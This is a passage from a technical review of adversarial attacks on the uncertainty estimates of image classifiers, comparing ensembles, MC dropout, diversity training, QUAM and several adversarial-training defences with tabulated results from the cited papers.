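The remaining possible explanation is that the attacker knows the ensemble's five networks exactly but not the defender's dropout masks, and new masks will always cause some disagreement between predictions. One could test this by fixing five dropout masks, revealing them to the attacker and checking whether the variance falls as far as the ensemble's.

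The hundredfold gap in variance between the attacked ensemble and dropout may also exaggerate the difference between them. When one class has nearly all the probability, increasing its lead in raw score by one point divides the remaining probability by about 2.7 and the variance by about 7.4. A lead only 2.3 points larger would therefore reduce the variance a hundredfold. The ensemble's networks, which were trained without dropout, may have reached somewhat larger leads under attack.

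Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust but would require more processing. By the perpendicular-gradient calculation, going from five members to twenty would double the budget an attacker needs and quadruple the computation.

### Ten passes or thirty

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that a direct attack on the dropout score weakens as the number of passes grows. At the two larger budgets, their AURC figures clearly support this in only one of four comparisons.

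| Network | Budget | 10 passes | 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0005 | 321.9 | 323.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.005 | 587.9 | 587.6 |
| VGG16 | 0.0005 | 308.4 | 312.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.005 | 521.2 | 433.9 |

For VGG16 at the larger budget, the softmax attack's results moved in the opposite direction. In the black-box tests, the number of passes made no apparent difference.

Extra dropout passes should not help much, because they only estimate the same average more precisely. The passes also share most of their weights, so their gradients are probably far more aligned than those of separate networks. If the cosine similarity between the passes' gradients were 0.9, averaging ten passes would reduce the effect of a small attack step to 95.4% of its effect on a single pass, and averaging thirty would reduce it to 95.0%.

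More passes help against an attacker who exploits random noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a randomised classifier that drew ten samples per image and misclassified some unaltered images 5–10% of the time by chance. An attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake. Similarly, an image whose uncertainty is slightly above the threshold might pass after a few tries. Using thirty passes instead of ten reduces the random error in the average by a factor of about 1.7.

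### Training the members to differ

If shared features are the problem, a defender can train the members to be less alike. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to do this without making the members less accurate. Their method lets every member favour the correct class but encourages them to disagree about the wrong ones.

For each training image, the method removes the true class from every member's probabilities and scales the remaining list to length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume that these lists span as arrows. It is 0 if two arrows coincide and 1 if all are perpendicular. Training then minimises

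Σ_m (−ln p_m(y)) − α · H(p̄) − β · ln D,

where α and β set the weight of the two added terms. The entropy term is necessary because without it the best solution gives the true class all the probability, leaving nothing to diversify.

With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution is for each member to divide its remaining probability among three wrong classes that no other member uses. An attack that pushes one member towards "frog" should then push another towards "truck", and the average prediction might stay correct.

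On CIFAR-10, diversity training raised a three-member ensemble's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%. It also reduced the transfer of attacks between members and slightly lowered the ensemble's error on clean images. Using five ordinary members gave part of the gain, with 37.4% accuracy under the same attack. Five members with diversity training reached 44.2%, which was lower than the result for three.

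These gains did not survive a stronger attack. Pang and colleagues' PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could cross the whole budget only by moving in the same direction every time. The re-test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used their published weights and the same budget:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
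| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the class boundary back towards the original. It succeeded on images where three attempts at PGD had failed, which shows that an evaluation using several near-copies of one method can miss weaknesses that a different method finds.

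The re-testers were right to be suspicious of the diverse ensemble's apparent robustness, but their reason rested on a comparison that mixed two attacks. At ε = 0.02, they set its 30.4% accuracy against 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble. In Pang and colleagues' results, the diverse ensemble led by 31.0% to 27.8% under the basic iterative method but trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD.

Two other ensemble defences fared little better. The first gave each network a different two-way split of the classes. Researchers re-testing it removed numerically unstable steps and changed the attack's loss, which cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, tried five random starts for each and kept any image that fooled the ensemble during the attack. The second took a majority vote among networks of different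 numerical precision. An attack that averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 PGD steps reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the same ε. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combining weak defences adds little against an attacker who knows about them.

Researchers have since tried other ways to make ensemble members differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced a penalty meant to reduce the overlap between the changes that fool different members. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes this penalty and another method, which trains each member on adversarial images made using the other members.

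### Diversity and uncertainty

Most of this work concerns accuracy. Pang and colleagues came closest to testing uncertainty when they used D to detect attacked images. They reported that it separated 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images well from 1,000 clean ones, but the attacks were standard ones, not designed to evade the detector. The re-test did not cover this detector, and it left as an exercise for readers whether the class-splitting ensemble would be more robust if it rejected every image on which its networks did not fully agree.

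Diversity training may make the uncertainty estimate less useful. With Pang and colleagues' settings for three members and ten classes, their formula for the ideal solution gives the true class a probability of about 0.59. Each member assigns about 0.14 to each of its three wrong classes. All three members are right, yet the mutual information is 0.45, higher than the 0.368 of case A, where two confident networks contradict each other. Real networks may not reach this solution, but the training pushes them to disagree on familiar images, which would make unfamiliar images stand out less.

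Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, compressed MNIST digits to points on a plane and mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across it, measured as mutual information. The map had "holes", areas far from any training digit where the network was certain. An attacker could find them without gradients by querying a grid of points, then turn the low-uncertainty points farthest from the training digits back into images. These images looked like garbage to a person, but the network classified them confidently.

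An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks had fewer holes than a single dropout network, presumably because one network's holes rarely coincide with another's. It also had fewer than an ensemble of ordinary networks, so combining members with dropout masks may help more than using either alone. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five dropout networks detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for one network.

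The experiment did measure uncertainty, but the attack did not try to lower it. The experiment also followed the set-up of Smith and Gal's other 2018 study, in which Feng and colleagues later found several errors. It is unclear whether those errors affected the ensemble test.

Gal and Smith also tried something close to an ensemble of unlimited size. They attacked a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo model of three classes of digits, drawing a new network for every gradient. At ε = 0.1, the attack changed 14% of the labels, barely more than the 10% that random noise changed. Against a single ordinary network, it changed 52%. But an attack that uses only one draw per gradient is weak. Feng and colleagues later defeated such models on MNIST with a better attack, so even a very large and varied set of networks is not enough protection.

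### Searching for a model that disagrees

Schweighofer and colleagues address the problem of similar members differently. Their method, QUAM, starts from one trained network and, for each new image, searches for other weights that fit the training data about as well but give a different prediction for that image. They call the resulting networks adversarial models. The attack changes the weights and leaves the image unchanged.

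For example, suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given a photograph of a lion. Some weight settings that classify the training photographs correctly would label the lion a cat, and others would label it a dog. Randomly initialized networks might all label it a cat and appear certain, whereas QUAM searches specifically for a network that labels it a dog.

If w is the original set of weights and v the new one, the search maximises

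KL(p_w(x) ‖ p_v(x)), while loss(v) ≤ loss(w) + γ,

where the loss is the average over the training data and γ is the small increase allowed. In practice, the search adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and gradually increases its weight. Searching for any disagreement kept producing similar models, so QUAM runs one search per class, each trying to make that class more probable. The uncertainty is the average divergence from the original prediction over all models met along the way, with more weight on those that fit the training data better.

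The table shows results on ImageNet without an attack. ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar images, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs of familiar classes that standard classifiers misclassify. The ensemble consisted of ten pretrained networks of different sizes.

| Test | Single network's entropy | MC dropout | Ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, AUROC | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
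| ImageNet-A, AUROC | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Finding wrong answers, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
| Average selective accuracy | 0.958 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

QUAM led on three tests and tied with the ensemble on the fourth. However, Schweighofer and colleagues chose some of its settings using two of the test sets, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, which may have inflated those two results. The method is also slow, taking about 45 seconds of GPU time per ImageNet image even though the search changed only the network's last layer.

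Schweighofer and colleagues evaluated "adversarial example detection" on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A and did not test QUAM against deliberately altered images. An attack that followed the gradient of QUAM's uncertainty would be slow, because every step would require a new set of searches. Forty steps at 45 seconds each would take half an hour per image, not counting the time to compute the gradient.

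An attacker could probably avoid the searches. In the ImageNet version, the models share every layer except the last, so each last layer receives the same features. If an attacker alters an image until its features match those of a typical training photograph, every possible last layer will give the two the same output. QUAM would then report the photograph's low uncertainty for the altered image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used feature matching against a different defence, a generative classifier on CIFAR-10 that relied on features from a fixed network, and succeeded every time. The same attack should work on an ensemble whose members differ only in their last layer. A version of QUAM that also changed earlier layers would be harder to attack.

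## Whether training can protect the uncertainty estimate

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks on the predicted class. At each training step, an attack such as PGD looks for the change to each image that most raises the loss, and the network then adjusts its weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

min_θ average over (x, y) of max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with δ inside the budget ε.

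This objective does not include uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, which Ledda and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026, argues that adversarial training still protects the uncertainty estimate. If so, defenders could use existing robust networks and would not need a special method.

### The uncertainty span

The team's measure is the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and the lowest entropy that an attacker can reach for one image:

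span(x) = max_δ H(f(x + δ)) − min_δ H(f(x + δ)).

Every attack on uncertainty either raises or lowers it on a given image, so a narrow span limits them all. The paper's displayed definition swaps the two directions, assigning the maximum to the over-confidence attack. The losses use the correct directions, with the stabilising loss giving the lower end of the span and the uniform-target loss giving the upper end.

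The theoretical argument assumes two classes, A and B, and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability that an image belongs to class A, and let α be the probability that the network gives A without an attack (not a step size here). Ordinary training leads to α = z. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of the labelled class by β, so the expected loss is

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β).

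Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives (1 − z)(α − β) = z(1 − α − β), and therefore

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471. Confidence falls because, if the network kept α at 0.9, the attacker could reduce the probability of class B to zero, making the loss infinite on the 10% of images labelled B. The loss is defined only when β is below one half, and for any such β, α lies between z and 0.5, so the adversarially trained network is never more certain than the ordinary one.

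The team concludes that a network that resists label changes also keeps attackers from reaching maximum entropy, because entropy with two classes is highest at the class boundary. They also conclude that attackers must lower entropy more to reach a given value, because it starts higher.

### Gaps in the argument

The second conclusion compares the networks before an attack, so it sets no limit on how far an attacker can lower the entropy. Suppose an attack can raise or lower the true class's lead in raw scores by 1 in both example networks.

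| Network | Starting entropy | Lowest | Highest | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (confidence 0.90) | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.542 | 0.376 |
| Adversarially trained (0.82) | 0.471 | 0.266 | 0.661 | 0.395 |

The less confident network loses more entropy when the raw scores shift by the same amount, and its span is slightly wider. Training can only give real protection by making the raw scores move less under attack. Adversarial training may well do this, but the theorem does not cover it. A defender who wants to accept the same share of clean images must also raise the entropy threshold, which reduces the benefit of the network's higher starting entropy.

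The first conclusion weakens with more classes. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.28 and the others have 0.08 each, entropy is 2.17 out of a maximum of 2.30, but the predicted label still leads by 0.20.

Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data, which removes epistemic uncertainty, so it does not apply to disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members. The team acknowledges that the theory covers only two classes and aleatoric uncertainty, and offers it as a guide for engineers.

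### Twenty-three robust networks

The experiments used 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The team attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the mean span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, or about 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy. Another network had a span of 0.149, but the team marked that figure as unreliable because networks of its type are known to mask gradients. On ImageNet, the mean span ranged from 1.348 to 2.272, or about 20% to 33% of the maximum. The comparison includes no undefended network, so it ranks the robust networks but doesn't measure how much the training narrowed their spans.

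All 23 are single networks scored by entropy, so these results are not evidence about the variance or mutual information of a dropout network or an ensemble.

As predicted, average confidence on clean images was below accuracy for 21 of the 23 networks. The over-confidence attack pushed it above accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet ones. The worst case was an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 55.6% accuracy, whose confidence rose from 1 point above accuracy to 28 points above.

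A narrow span is useful only if the score is still informative. A classifier that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero but be worthless for selective prediction. The team's test with unfamiliar images suggests that this is a practical concern. The test mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 MNIST digits or 800 CIFAR-100 pictures, and the attack lowered the entropy of only the unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC for six networks, labelled as in the paper.

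| Network | Mean span | Digits, no attack | Digits, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | 0.347 | 0.602 | 0.541 | 0.816 | 0.651 |
| C6 | 0.374 | 0.651 | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.674 |
| C5 | 0.380 | 0.668 | 0.599 | 0.823 | 0.655 |
| C4 | 0.555 | 0.777 | 0.745 | 0.830 | 0.676 |
| C9 | 0.560 | 0.724 | 0.635 | 0.818 | 0.642 |
| C14 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.914 | 0.840 | 0.348 |

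Five of the six networks still ranked unfamiliar images better than chance under attack. This is an improvement over the undefended ensembles in Ledda and colleagues' earlier tests, where the same attack budget completely reversed the ranking. But even without an attack, the three networks with the narrowest spans could barely distinguish handwritten digits from colour photographs, while the one with the widest span did so easily.

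The team's explanation is that entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, whereas uncertainty about digits comes from missing knowledge. Low confidence on ordinary photographs probably also contributes, because it makes digits harder to distinguish by their uncertainty. For the three narrowest networks, average confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images was 27 to 32 percentage points below accuracy.

Robust accuracy also predicts the span poorly. Network C2 ranked thirteenth of the 15 in accuracy under attack but had the narrowest reliable span, and its confidence on clean images was 39 points below its accuracy. The journal version of *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* adds a robust segmentation model tested on Pascal-VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs.

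### The ranking attack on an adversarially trained network

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE, their attack on the ranking of right and wrong answers, on an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 and an ordinary one. The table gives AURC × 1000 on ImageNet for white-box attacks. The last row, calculated from the error rates, gives the value if every wrong answer were ranked above every right one.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
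|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Worst ranking | 558 | 574 |

At a perturbation size of 0.0005, adversarial training cut the rise in AURC from 222 points to 71. At 0.005, little more than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, it no longer gave any protection, and the attack almost completely reversed both networks' uncertainty rankings. The adversarially trained network's figure was slightly higher there because it makes more errors (its accuracy was 76.6%, against 77.7%), not because it resisted the attack less.

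The black-box results showed the same pattern. At a budget of 0.005, the AURC was 127.3 instead of 185.1, but at 0.05 the two values were close, at 295.5 and 300.9.

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training brings no significant gain, which is fair for larger perturbation budgets but understates the gain at smaller ones. They suspect that the training focuses on large changes that push images across the decision boundary, whereas ACE needs only small changes. They suggest training on ACE images or with a range of smaller budgets.

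Adversarial training may also be more effective than their test showed. The network they tested was trained with AdvProp, which is meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, so it may be less robust than the RobustBench networks.

Even a narrow span doesn't rule out this attack, because many right and wrong answers have similar scores. The span would have to be small compared with the differences in score between images, and the mean span isn't enough to establish that.

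### Attacking the spread during training

If ordinary adversarial training ignores the spread of predictions, a defender can put the spread into the training loss. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, did this for an ensemble of five dropout networks, with ten passes through each at test time. For every batch of images they draw a budget ε between 0 and 0.02 and take one step that should lower the mutual information I:

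x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ I(x)).

The networks then minimise their classification loss plus

5 · ((I(x′) − I(x)) / ln K − ε / 0.02)²,

where K is the number of classes. The added term is zero when mutual information rises in proportion to the size of the change. At the full budget, about five brightness levels, it asks for a rise of ln K, the largest possible. The ensemble thus learns to disagree about images that lie just off the training data, even when the change was meant to produce agreement.

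The next table compares this method with ordinary training and with adversarial training on one-step attacks against the classification loss. The scores are AUROCs for false-alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The attack is the same single step used in training, applied to the unfamiliar images.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Attack | Ordinary | Trained on loss attacks | Trained on uncertainty attacks |
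|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | none | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| | one step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | none | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | one step | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | none | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| | one step | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | none | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| | one step | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The column for loss attacks shows directly that ordinary adversarial training did not protect the spread here. Ensembles trained this way did as badly under attack as undefended ones, or slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues' attack on the uncertainty of adversarially trained ensembles also suggests that such training doesn't protect it. The training here was mild, using single-step attacks and leaving half the images clean, so a stronger version might do better.

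Training on uncertainty attacks looks far better, but the CIFAR-10 results give reason for doubt. An attack meant to hide the house numbers made them easier to detect, raising the score from 0.68 to 0.84, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The added loss term rewards the ensemble when a step towards lower mutual information ends at a higher value, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide to how mutual information changes over a step of that size. Everett and colleagues left many-step attacks to future work, so it is unknown whether the defence withstands PGD.

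The method may also make false alarms easier to cause. An ensemble whose members learn to disagree strongly after a change of five brightness levels should, if anything, have a wider uncertainty span than before. Everett and colleagues tested only attacks that lower uncertainty.

The training lowered clean accuracy by at most 2% on most datasets, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on a 200-class part of ImageNet. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.25, partly because the five networks have to train together.

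### Training on calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo took a similar approach to calibration, training networks only on images whose confidence a white-box attack had raised or lowered without changing the label. They also proposed compression scaling, which leaves the network unchanged and maps its low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. They tested both defenses on CIFAR-100 against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, which does target the calibration they were trying to protect.

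| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| ResNet-50, calibration-attack training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-50, compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| ViT, none | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| ViT, ordinary adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
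| ViT, calibration-attack training | 0.922 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| ViT, compression scaling | 0.938 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Training on the specific attack lowered accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did, but it also protected calibration less, probably because the training images came from the white-box version of the attack, which was often the weaker one. Neither kind of training kept the calibration error close to its level before the attack.

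Three of the most robust CIFAR-100 networks on RobustBench ended up with much lower calibration errors, between 0.209 and 0.248. But they were already poorly calibrated before the attack (0.137 to 0.190), and their clean accuracy was only 62% to 69%.

Compression scaling did best by a wide margin. It raises low confidence scores, which brings the average closer to the accuracy because most answers are right. But it keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not improve selective prediction, which depends on their ranking.

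### Training against a random attacker

In ordinary adversarial training, the network prepares for one fixed attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the attack as random instead. Their training replaces the probability of the label for an image by its average over many possible attacked versions x′:

p(y | x, θ) = E_{x′}[p(y | x′, θ)].

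In the version called MIX, 40% of the training images get only random noise. The other 60% get noise plus a one-step attack, split equally among attacks on the classification loss, Carlini and Wagner's loss, and the predictive entropy. The predictive model is a small Bayesian network for MNIST, trained with variational inference. The table shows results for attacks with a Euclidean length of 2, including one that raises predictive entropy.

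| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, entropy attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

MIX did not reduce clean accuracy, and it greatly improved accuracy under PGD. Its benefit against the entropy attack is less clear, since its log loss was no better than the undefended network's.

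Arce and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training did worse than no defence under the entropy attack, and suggest that the attack exploits poor calibration. Most of the gap already existed on clean images. The attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 8 points and the undefended network's by 7, so the result reflects a badly fitted network more than a special weakness to entropy attacks.

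Their version of PGD+ also differs from Feng and colleagues' original. After changing the label, it raises the entropy instead of lowering it, which moves images back towards the boundary. This probably explains why the undefended network kept 53% accuracy under PGD+ but only 6% under plain PGD. The figures for this attack therefore do not show how well the defence handles confident errors.

In a further test, Arce and colleagues did attack the defended measure in both directions. They mixed digits with FashionMNIST pictures, raised the entropy of the digits while changing their labels, and lowered the entropy of the clothing. The system then answered only for the half of the images it was more certain about. MIX, and a variant in which a second neural network learns to generate the attacks, had the highest accuracy at every attack strength, though the paper gives these results only as a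 graph. Of the experiments on training defences here, this comes closest to what a defender needs to know, but it used one small network and one easy dataset, and did not test dropout or an ensemble.

### Evidential adversarial training

Evidential networks are designed to estimate uncertainty from a single prediction instead of many. The network outputs a number a_c ≥ 1 for each class c, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is a_c / S, where S is the sum of the numbers, and a larger S means the distribution is more concentrated. Outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both predict 90% for the first class, but the second pair represents much more evidence for that figure.

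*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) combines this with adversarial training. During training, PGD searches for the change to the image that most distorts the logarithms of the network's outputs. The network learns to keep these logarithms close for the clean and attacked images while classifying the clean image correctly. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), so for ρ = 0.1 no probability can rise by more than about 22%. Training encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one.

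They compared the method with six kinds of adversarial training, mainly on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. If a share e of the answers is wrong, AUGRC is e²/2 when the images are ranked perfectly by uncertainty and e/2 when they are ranked at random. The table lists these two values alongside the results under AutoAttack with basic data augmentation. IKL-AT penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions. All figures in the table are in per cent.

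| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked AUGRC | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 21.9 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 22.3 |

Sournac and colleagues found that higher accuracy under attack does not reliably come with a better uncertainty ranking. IKL-AT, for example, classified more attacked images correctly than ordinary adversarial training did, but its AUGRC was worse. This weakens the case for choosing a network by its robust accuracy and assuming that its uncertainty estimates will also be good. The evidential method had the best AUGRC of all those tested. Its clean accuracy of 88.2% was higher than that of the two others in the table, but well below the 95% of the ordinary ResNet-18 in Galil and El-Yaniv's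 CIFAR-10 tests.

All three rankings in the table are suspiciously good. With ordinary adversarial training, the ranking covers 95% of the distance from random to perfect under attack but only 73% on clean images, so AutoAttack made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, and its standard implementation returns the original image when the attack fails. The images it does change can end up just past the class boundary, where uncertainty is highest.

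By contrast, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255 lowered the uncertainty of an undefended CLIP model on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned the model with a similar Dirichlet method to restore higher uncertainty on attacked images.

The evidential method does not seem to depend on attacking the evidence during training. When Sournac and colleagues trained against an attack on the ordinary classification loss instead, AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. Their main tests also attacked only the label. A harder test would follow PGD+ and lower the predictive entropy once the label has changed, because their system uses that entropy to reject images.
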